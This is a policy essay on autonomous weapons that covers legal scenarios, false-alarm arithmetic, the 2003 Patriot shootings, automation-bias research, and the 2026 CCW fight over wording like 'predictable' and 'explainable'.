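*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by UNIDIR in June, contains fictional cases for working through such differences. It appears to be the work that UNIDIR (2026) first announced as a "field manual". In one case, which resembles the defence of a ship, fast drones approach an airbase. The main legal issue is proportionality, since wreckage may fall on people living nearby. In another, an army wants to destroy a supply convoy at a canal bridge before it reaches a more populated area. The military lorries look like commercial ones, civilian vehicles have mixed with them, and cloud will soon weaken the sensors. Here the main issue is distinction. The compendium deliberately gives no legal conclusions.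 Its users change one condition, such as the amount of civilian traffic, and consider whether their answer still holds.

Persi Paoli and colleagues also suggest asking whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. This standard is more practical than perfection, and it fits the duty to choose the means of attack that spares civilians. But it sets a low bar when the alternative is bad. A munition that hits fewer buses than inaccurate artillery may still hit far too many, so the weapon also has to meet a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the alternative.

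A third case, a convoy on a mountain road, shows how easily a commander might lower that standard. If the convoy reaches the steep upper part of the pass, overhead observation becomes very difficult, and in one variant only autonomous systems could still attack it. The munition would be most useful where the crew could not check the target or call off the dive.

Misidentification is still a risk at sea. New Lines Magazine reports that in December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

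### Limits that work without an explanation

The ICRC (2026) wrote that users of autonomous weapons are unlikely to know who or what will be struck, or when and where. This fairly describes a munition searching sixteen square kilometres, but it is too sweeping for the ship's gun. Limits on area and duration narrow where and when a weapon can strike, even if its network remains just as opaque.

Suppose the munition's square contains five civilian vehicles per square kilometre at launch, and two more drive in every minute. Over half an hour, the munition could come across

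5 × 16 + 2 × 30 = 140 civilian vehicles

If the crew shrinks the square to 2 by 2 kilometres and the flight to ten minutes, the number falls to about 30, assuming that traffic enters in proportion to the length of the boundary. The chance that the network mistakes at least one of them for an armoured vehicle, if it examines them all and its errors are independent, is then:

| False-alarm rate | 4 by 4 km, 30 minutes | 2 by 2 km, 10 minutes |
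|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 3% |
| 2% | 94% | 45% |

The smaller square helps at both error rates. But if the army covers the original area with four small squares, one after another, the munitions could encounter 120 vehicles in all, and at the lower rate the overall chance returns to 11%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being able to inspect each small square properly just before launch and skip those with traffic.

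When the commander does not know the false-alarm rate, the best protection comes from limits that remove whatever the weapon could hit by mistake. If soldiers have closed the roads and a reconnaissance drone has found no civilian vehicles, how the network classifies tractors hardly matters. The ICRC's recommendation, quoted in the compendium, would provide this protection by restricting autonomous weapons to places where civilians and civilian objects are not present. It would rule out the farmland near the town. But even an area without civilians can contain people whom the law protects. In the compendium's case of an attack on mountain trenches, users have to consider wounded and surrendering soldiers, and possibly a small medical post.

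A limit on the type of target works well if it is based on something simple to measure. Engineers could add a neural network to the ship's gun to tell missiles from decoys, and still allow the gun to fire only at objects that meet the three original limits. No error by the network could then make the gun fire at a slow fishing boat. The munition has no equally good safeguard, because neither size nor speed separates a tank from a combine harvester. Restricting the munition to armoured vehicles specifies what its network should detect, but doesn't guarantee that the network will detect only that.

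Limiting the number of attacks caps the damage even from faults that nobody has foreseen. The munition has one warhead, so one launch can cause at most one wrongful strike. But if the army launches 20 at once and the network mistakes a common make of van for a tank, all 20 may hit vans. A commander could instead launch two and wait for someone to check the results before launching more. This would be slow, and the enemy might use the time to hide its tanks.

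### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot missile system shows what can happen when a weapon's settings do not fit its mission, and that a weapon can mislead its crew without being a neural network. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing the Tornado's two crew and the Navy pilot, named as Nathan White in The Register (2004). A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News.

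The Patriot's computer identified targets by rules, comparing an object's flight path and other characteristics with programmed criteria. It also sent a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), to which friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado began descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and it did not reply to the IFF challenge. The battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the crew, who had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

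The inquiry found many contributing causes. The criteria were far too broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had little practice at recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

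Any engineer with access to the criteria could have read them. This did not prevent the loss of the Tornado, but it made the cause much easier to find, because investigators could identify a particular set of rules and explain why they were too broad. Had a neural network given the Tornado a score of 0.95 for "anti-radiation missile", investigators might have known only that the classification was wrong.

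The American inquiry, by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance throughout the invasion. In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, it described the operating protocol as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that attacks on friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two aircraft and the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots appear to have shot down. Within weeks of the shootings, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British, and that a system unable to tell aircraft from missiles needed much stricter rules.

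The Board also concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. A greater role for operators is only part of the remedy, because the crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but had no source of information other than the machine they were supposed to be checking.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

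Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, is a greater danger than the technology itself. The Patriot case only partly supports this, since better criteria would have prevented the mistake no matter how much the crew trusted the system.

An armed force can teach its people to trust a machine or to doubt it. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot automate air defence in much the same way, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) shows that the two services used them very differently. The Army's default was automatic engagement, and its training relied on rote drills. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them that the equipment might fail. Yet an Aegis ship, the *Vincennes*, shot down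 an Iranian airliner in 1988. The system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported that it was military and descending.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

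Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI. The researchers estimate from their model that the rate rises from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then falls to 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge leads to overconfidence in AI and that greater knowledge corrects it.

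The correction may be weaker than it looks. Judging by the published coefficients, the 16% seems to be the model's prediction for a background score of 1, but nobody in the study scored above 0.86. At 0.86 the model gives about 19%, roughly the same as for people who know nothing about AI. Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias. In the practice rounds, people identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than the 2.5 they would have got by guessing, so taking advice was reasonable. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, whereas a Patriot crew believed it was about to die.

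Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, while making the task harder raised it by 3.5. If crews behave similarly, they will rely on a weapon mainly because the task is hard, and a good or bad test report will make little difference. Commanders therefore cannot count on a warning in the manual to make a crew cautious, and would do better to enforce limits that apply whatever the crew believes.

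Experience with a weapon can make automation bias more likely, although Horowitz (2026), writing about AI and nuclear stability, expects growing experience to make it less likely. As Kahn and colleagues explain, the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War was one reason its operators trusted it in 2003. A crew that has watched the munition hit 50 tanks in June may be too confident in August. Training should probably include recordings of the weapon's worst mistakes, even if such mistakes are rare.

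### Whether trained judgement can take the place of understanding

Wood and Rebera argue that a commander can sometimes use an opaque weapon responsibly by relying on trained judgement. Experienced people, they say, notice what matters in a situation without following rules, and can learn to recognise in the same way when a machine is near its limits. But tiredness and overload deplete judgement. A commander may therefore hand a task to an opaque system if keeping it would exhaust the judgement needed for more important decisions and no colleague or more transparent system can take it on.

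They imagine a commander watching an enemy mobilise on several fronts, who might delegate only the interception of incoming missiles and drones. The argument from overload is convincing there, because the attacks may come faster than people can handle them and the targets are narrowly defined. For the same reasons, overload may justify letting the ship's gun fire by itself. The argument is much weaker for the munition near the town, since overload is seldom a reason to start a search for tanks among civilian traffic.

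Under this argument, commanders must also assess their own judgement, and exhausted people are often bad at noticing how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it. This works if the superior is rested and paying attention. They also suggest that someone who has delegated tasks should finish the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But that person would then have little judgement left to respond to an attack that night.

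Commanders also need feedback to develop intuition, and they may never find out what the munition hit behind enemy lines. Wood and Rebera hold that good judgement can't be quantified, so a reviewer has no obvious way to certify it. The forecasting test with recorded scenes could still check part of it, and a crew that cannot predict the munition's mistakes should not rely on intuition.

They accept that they have no sure way to stop people from losing a skill when those people always delegate it first. They also require a "minimal" understanding of the system without defining "minimal", and treat limits on area and time as a last resort for people who must deploy a weapon they only partly understand. It seems safer to start with those limits, because a closed road protects a bus even when the commander's judgement is poor.

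*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people command increasingly autonomous machines instead of controlling them closely. The proposal is modelled on mission command, in which a leader sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out the details. However, a commander who accepts a 1% risk of a wrongful strike needs to know that the weapon can stay within that limit.

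### What to record so that investigators can reconstruct a strike

Suppose the munition hits a bus. Investigators will have to find out whether the crew broke a limit, the commander ignored a warning, or the network made a mistake that nobody had foreseen. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how a state would document a weapon's choice of targets so that it could investigate alleged violations. For the munition, the record would have to answer at least these questions:

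| Question | What the army needs to keep |
|---|---|
| Was this the approved weapon, used within its limits? | Software version, threshold, coordinates of the square, launch time and time limit |
| What did the commander know? | Reconnaissance pictures, count of civilian vehicles, test results supplied, reasons for the launch |
| What did the munition detect? | The original pictures of the bus, with scores, times, positions and any sensor faults |
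| Could the operator have stopped it? | A recording of the operator's screen, the commands sent, and the state of the radio link |
| Has it made similar mistakes before? | Pictures and scores of objects on earlier flights, including those it did not attack |

The last row is easy to overlook. If the munition gave 30 other buses scores just below 0.90 and flew on, the strike was probably not a freak event, and the army could have noticed the problem sooner.

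The pictures are the hardest part to save, because they have to leave the munition before it explodes. An uncompressed picture of 640 by 640 pixels takes up about 1.2 megabytes. At ten pictures a second, sending them all would need a link of nearly 100 megabits per second, which is a lot to expect from a small munition under jamming. Sending only the ten pictures that trigger a dive, 12 megabytes in total, would need about 5 megabits per second over the 20-second dive. Ordinary compression would reduce this, but it alters the pixels slightly and might change the network's score. The army should therefore keep at least these ten pictures exactly as the network received them.

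If investigators have the original pictures and a stored copy of the right software version, they can rerun the network and check that it produces the same scores. They can then edit out the dust or the roof rack and see whether the scores fall. This is a large advantage over investigating a human mistake, because no one can put a soldier back into the same moment with one detail changed.

The Tornado inquiry shows how much an investigation depends on who holds the records. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that they could not have built up such an accurate picture without the help of the US Army, an ally that also wanted to find the cause. The families of bus passengers on the other side of a war can't expect that kind of cooperation. An army that wants others to believe its findings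 should at least store the records outside the unit that launched the weapon, where the crew cannot alter them.

### Signs that approval should end

A reviewer may already have ordered units to stop using the munition if it hits a civilian vehicle, but commanders should look for earlier warning signs. The simplest is a change in the surroundings, such as snow, the start of the harvest, new enemy camouflage, or civilians fitting steel plates to their vans. The weapon's own records can provide others. If far more vehicles than in the trials score between 0.5 and 0.9, the network is probably processing things it was not trained on, even if the weapon has not yet attacked any of them. Missing obvious tanks is also a warning, even though no civilian is hurt, because it means the trials no longer describe the weapon's behaviour.

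The army can also count how often operators have to cancel a dive. Suppose they had to cancel 2% of dives during the trials, or about one in 50. If that rate hadn't changed and the errors were independent, a rule to suspend the munition after four cancellations in 50 dives would stop it needlessly less than 2% of the time. If the true rate had risen to 10%, the rule would catch the problem within 50 dives about 75% of the time. A stricter rule would catch more problems but interrupt more missions, and the right balance again depends on the mission, so two cancellations might be enough near a town.

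This count assumes that operators notice the munition's mistakes. If they have come to trust it, they may cancel fewer dives even as it gets worse, and the figures will seem to improve. Someone outside the unit should therefore judge a random sample of recorded dives without knowing what the operators decided, then compare those judgments with the operators' decisions.

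## Writing the requirement into international and national rules

An army that sets limits on its own weapons can lift those limits when a war goes badly. An international rule would make that harder, but the members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a binding one. Their drafts show how hard it is to turn "predictable" and "understandable" into wording that every state will accept. National and allied policies use more of this language than the international text, perhaps because a government can change its own policy at any time.

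### How the four words came into the draft

CCW members set up informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The formal Group that followed agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, among other things, IHL applies fully to these weapons, people remain responsible for using them, and risk assessment should be part of design and testing. None of the principles contains the words predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable. The Group's 2019 report also listed risks for states to consider, including unintended attacks and loss of control over the system. An unpredictable weapon could cause these problems, but the list sets no standard for how predictable a weapon has to be.

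Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations on binding rules at the CCW's review conference that year. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but this won little support, and the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the Group agreed in 2023 that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. It also recommended training operators and limiting a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits can protect civilians even from a weapon that nobody understands, which may be why states could agree on them without first agreeing on what it means to understand a weapon.

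The words predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability came in with the "rolling text", a draft that the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. They appear in an early version, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates to 26 November 2024. The CCW GGE on LAWS text of 18 December 2025 no longer included them. It instead called on states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood by" a series of steps, beginning with testing and evaluation. This wording sets out how the weapon is to be understood but does not specify who must understand it.

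Observers, such as campaign groups and states outside the treaty, could comment on this version. The chair presented the changes to them at an online meeting in January (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). In March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the Group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of the section (*Box IV*, 2026). The phrase implied that the measures below it were not legal obligations, and the coalition wanted a binding instrument.

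The four words returned in the draft report of 7 July 2026, in a provision numbered 39(c). The same provision was 40(c) in the chair's suggestions of August and 39(c) again in the draft of 3 September, so a paragraph number means little without a date:

| Date | Text | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Guiding principles | None of the four words |
| 2023 | Report of the Group | Limits on use, and training |
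| 26 November 2024 | Rolling text | All four words |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | None of the four; capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft report | All four words, in 39(c) |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft | Three words, without "explainable" |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report | None of the four; use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |

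### The case for keeping them

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four words, on 2 September. Another paragraph of the draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan argued that people cannot make this judgement unless they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that the judgement is worth little unless the weapon consistently behaves that way (reliability). The draft also required individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan said depend on traceability and explainability.

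The first half of this argument is hard to fault. The second half makes a stronger case for traceability than for explainability, because an investigator with good records can often show that a commander ignored a warning even if nobody can explain why the network gave a bus a high score.

Peru also wanted all four words, which it considered key to compliance with IHL. Mexico and Spain named only predictability, explainability and traceability. Mexico welcomed them as a foundation for human control and accountability, and Spain called them cornerstones of compliance with IHL. Ukraine, which is at war, defended only predictability and reliability by name. It regarded them as common sense, since anyone responsible for using such a weapon would want both.

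Several states would accept the words with a qualifier. In August the chair had removed "adequate" because some delegations found it ambiguous. Türkiye objected that without it, the provision could be read as demanding a guarantee that nobody can give for a learning system or any other complex system, even one with a human operator. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", as France had proposed. According to the United Nations record of that afternoon, Australia also said that people should be able to predict and explain the weapon well enough to inform their judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within IHL.

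The United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms without a distinct legal meaning. It was most concerned about "traceable", which diplomats might take to mean that investigators can trace an attack to a responsible person. Engineers usually mean that they can reconstruct where a model's data came from and how it reached an output. The United Kingdom therefore suggested keeping only "explainable" and asking that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to those who decide on its development and use.

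The warning about the word's two meanings is helpful, but the remedy seems wrong. A record of the pictures, scores and software version is much easier to produce than an explanation of the score. Armies already know how to meet a requirement that a system be "traceable", so that would be the word to keep if only one of the two could stay.

### The case against them

Russia told the Group that it still did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. The complaint is fair, because people use these terms loosely. It is less persuasive as a reason to have no such provision, because the law of war already relies on terms that no treaty defines precisely. Additional Protocol I, for instance, forbids "excessive" harm to civilians without setting a numerical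 limit.

Definitions were also on offer. The next day, Nottingham University proposed the following, as the United Nations transcript records:

- Traceability is the recording, keeping and reconstruction of a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has its anticipated effects.
- Predictability is the ability to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
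- Explainability is an understanding of its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in the same conditions.

The list would have been good enough to start from, although its last item describes understandability more than explainability. States would also argue over what counts as "foreseeable conditions". For example, a state could say that it had not foreseen the harvest.

The United States objected that IHL contains no free-standing duty to understand a weapon, and argued that the provision therefore had to refer to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It proposed instead that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with the IHL rules on attack. States would do this by testing and evaluating the weapon to assess its reliability. Israel said that it was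 unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to IHL, and supported deleting the provision.

The United States is right that no treaty contains such a general duty. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security replied that predictability is an implicit practical necessity, because the rules on proportionality and precautions depend on people being able to foresee the effects of an attack. The two positions are compatible, because a commander's need to foresee the effects of a particular attack does not create a legal duty to make every weapon predictable in general. But the paragraph used the word "should", which made it a recommendation rather than a restatement of the law. Switzerland observed that "should" left room for measures that go beyond IHL. The American objection is therefore a better argument for rewording the provision than for removing it.

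Under the American version, states also only had to assess reliability. An army could comply with that part of the sentence by testing its munition, even if it found that the munition attacks one bus in ten. The existing rules on attack would still forbid launching it near buses.

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested avoiding the dispute by writing out what the words require and spreading it through the text. They argued that much of this was already there. A paragraph prohibiting weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate covered predictability, the paragraphs on testing and on bias in training data covered reliability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon's expected use and effects covered explainability. Only traceability had no proper place, so they proposed adding that states should keep records, such as operational logs,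 from which they can review how the weapon functioned. This was probably the best proposal of the session, because it gave Russia no undefined label to object to and an inspector could check whether a state had followed it.

### The last two days

On the morning of 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. It dropped "explainable" and restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". Earlier drafts had called on states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". The new draft changed this to "can be understood", which the United States had proposed the day before. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it is difficult to ensure that anyone actually understands something.

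Pakistan, Austria, Peru and Chile regretted the removal of "explainable", and the Stop Killer Robots campaign saw no reason for it. Most states that spoke could accept the draft as a package. Türkiye wanted a qualifier for "predictable" too. Pakistan replied that it was open to any qualifier and was not seeking absolute predictability, which it agreed nobody can achieve. Ireland and Austria were also ready to look for other wording. By Thursday afternoon, the dispute over perfect predictability had largely ended, and the remaining question was whether the text would mention these properties at all. The United States still preferred to delete the provision, but was willing to work on the concepts if others insisted.

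On Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. That evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight while officially remaining on its last scheduled day, and called the parties into a closed session. They adopted the report in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch found that it no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also omitted earlier references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and covered only IHL, whereas earlier drafts had covered all international law.

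Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The Washington Post named the same two countries, citing documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises the Post's report, says that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds from the same source that the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up.

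Neither government answered the Post's questions, and there is no public record of the closed session to check the account against. The account is consistent with what both governments had said in the open meetings, however, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair had already dropped the word "explainable" on Thursday morning in an attempt at compromise, so the events of the last night cannot explain its loss. The United States and Russia then pressed to remove the rest, and Israel openly supported deleting the provision.

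States that had called Thursday's text their minimum accepted a weaker one on Saturday. The CCW decides by consensus, so the alternative was no report after three years of work.

### What the adopted report kept

The chair described the report to diplomats the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that IHL applies to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with IHL. It also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These provisions rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances can be understood.

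Only this phrase remains of the demand for understandable weapons. Suppose an army has a 300-page test report showing that the munition attacks tractors that trail dust, but no crew has read it. The munition's effects can be understood, but the crews who launch it do not understand them. The army would have failed to comply with the December wording but arguably complies with the new wording, unless another provision requires it to train its crews.

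The phrase still excludes some weapons, such as a swarm whose members interact in ways that nobody, including the developer, can work out or discover by testing. Nobody can understand the effects of such a swarm, so the army could not comply by writing a longer report. The requirement covers the weapon's effects, not the calculations inside its network, so an opaque munition could meet it through good trials in the right conditions. If the chair's summary follows the final wording closely, the report has also lost the earlier reference to "capabilities and limitations". That would matter to testers, because they can look for a limitation of the weapon itself, such as a weakness in snow, before anyone has planned an attack.

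The drafts also contained the separate ban the ICRC had endorsed on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. The United States was willing to work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but opposed a new prohibition, which it thought existing ones already covered. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL, and the chair refers to prohibitions. Neither account gives the wording, so it is unclear from them whether the adopted text kept a separate ban on unforeseeable effects.

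None of this is binding. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the final session that it would join consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. The following week, Russia maintained that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions on AI-enabled weapons.

### Two more years of drafting

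The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. By then 70 of the treaty's 128 parties wanted to negotiate a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots figures cited by Human Rights Watch, but they did not get a mandate to do so. Instead, the Group will spend until late 2028 elaborating an instrument and will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

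Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused the word "negotiate" and the parties settled on "develop". The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and reminded states that 163 of them had backed a UN resolution in October in favour of negotiating a treaty.

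The new mandate leaves the four words out of the starting text, but states can still propose them again. Ireland had said in September that it regarded the elements as a list that later negotiators could add to, and Chile called the text a starting point. However, any party can still block such an addition, as in September.

Supporters of stronger wording could write their own treaty outside the CCW, as states did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and word it as they liked. But the United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both those treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Drafters therefore have to choose between weak wording that might cover the main military powers and strong wording that almost certainly would not. The advantage of weak wording is limited, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that agree to be bound by it, so even a text that every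 state had approved might not bind those that weakened it.

### American, NATO and Chinese rules

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tests must give reason to expect that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions.

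These requirements are demanding for the loitering munition. Summer trials without camouflage would not satisfy them, because the directive requires weapons to work against an enemy who reacts. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but an interface can be clear even if the network behind it is opaque. The operator might understand the box around the tractor, the score of 0.93 and the "cancel" button without knowing why the network picked out the tractor.

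The directive distinguishes between missions, much as the calculations for the gun and the munition do. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against fast or massed attacks are exempt if they do not select people as targets. This exemption would cover the ship's gun but not the munition. Officials can also waive the review when the military need is urgent, which may be when an army has tested a weapon least.

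The 2023 version also requires AI in weapons to conform to the department's ethical principles, which call for AI to be traceable and reliable. The United States asked the Group in Geneva to delete a provision containing two words that its own policy uses. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because a government interprets its own policy, while other states and perhaps courts would help to interpret an international text. But the policy's use of these words makes it harder to argue that they are too vague for an army to work with.

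That policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 28 September at the latest. The government had not released a new version by late September. Xinhua's 谭 notes that several provisions of the 2023 directive, including the reliance on human judgement, resemble those that disappeared from the UN text. If the new version drops them too, the United States will have no visible commitment to these properties in either the directive or the UN text. Other governments could cite the provisions in the next round of talks if the new version keeps them.

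NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The reliability principle requires well-defined uses and testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Predictability is not one of the six, though testing a system for a defined use comes close to it. The members, including the United States and Türkiye, agreed to the principles as policy. The principles cover all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, which probably made agreement easier. NATO leaves its members to decide what "appropriately" requires, which can be much more for a program that chooses targets than for one that orders spare parts.

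China has instead proposed a ban on a small class of weapons. A working paper it submitted in 2022 describes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by themselves in ways that can exceed human expectations. The last feature comes closest to a test of predictability. But China treats the five as belonging together, so a weapon that lacks one of them seems to fall outside the ban. The munition would be acceptable on this definition even if no test had included a tractor, because its crew can cancel an attack while the radio works and its network does not learn in flight.

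In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the countries that wanted new law, but only on the use of the weapons, which would leave states free to develop and stockpile them. In September 2026 China welcomed the adopted report but told the Group that it had made concessions and still had concerns about some paragraphs. Its general statement did not specify which ones.

### What a drafter gains or loses with each word

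The words differ in which weapons they would stop. The table applies three of them to weapons discussed earlier, assuming that the munition did well in its trials and that nobody can explain its network's scores:

| Weapon | "Predictable" | "Explainable" | "Effects can be anticipated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun on the open sea | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Drifting contact mine | Fails | Passes | Fails |
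| Munition in conditions like its trials | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Same munition during the harvest | Unclear | Fails | Fails |
| Swarm in a city that keeps learning | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Requiring only that a weapon be "explainable" gives the least sensible results. The rule would permit a mine that may sink a ferry and prohibit a munition that may be safer for civilians than the artillery it replaces. Drafters could soften it by accepting partial explanations, but a manufacturer could then comply with a heat map that shows very little about the network. The British version, which requires explanations that serve those who decide on development and use, avoids some of these problems because it places the demand on developers and reviewers, who have months, rather than on an operator with only seconds. Even so, "explainable" is more useful in a list of aims than as a condition for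 using a weapon.

A requirement that a weapon be "predictable" can be applied early, because a buyer can put it into a contract and testers can check it by comparing results in trials and exercises. Its weakness, which appears in the fourth row, is that the word describes the weapon and not where it is used. The army can therefore cite excellent trials in June when it launches the munition over a harvest in August. Nottingham University's "foreseeable conditions of use" would help, as would the requirement to test in environments representative of the intended use.

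The wording "effects can be anticipated" concerns a particular attack in a particular place, so it covers the munition's use during the harvest. It is also close to existing law, which makes it easier to defend against the American objection, and it applies equally to a mine and a neural network. However, it puts most of the burden on the commander, whose decision comes after many other people's. A developer who did no winter trials has broken no rule under this wording, but a commander who needs the munition in January must either break the rule or leave the munition in the store. A commander could also claim to have anticipated almost any effect, unless the text requires evidence from tests.

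Adding "adequately" or "sufficiently" to any of these words makes it easier for states to agree but harder to compare their standards. One state might consider the munition adequately predictable with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and another with a rate of 2%. In the full-sized square near the town, the chance of at least one mistake is 13% at the lower rate and 94% at the higher one. A treaty is unlikely to set a figure, and it shouldn't, because the right one varies so much with the mission. Australia's approach, which requires the weapon to be predictable enough for a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful, is better than an adverb alone. Under that requirement, a rate of 2% is plainly too high for the square, though it might be acceptable in an empty desert.

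Whether a rule says "should" or "must" can matter more than whether it includes an adjective such as "predictable". "States should ensure that weapons are predictable" leaves a government free to decline, while "states must not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate" does not. Türkiye, Russia and the United States spent much of September on such verbs, which campaigners may overlook if they look only for missing adjectives.

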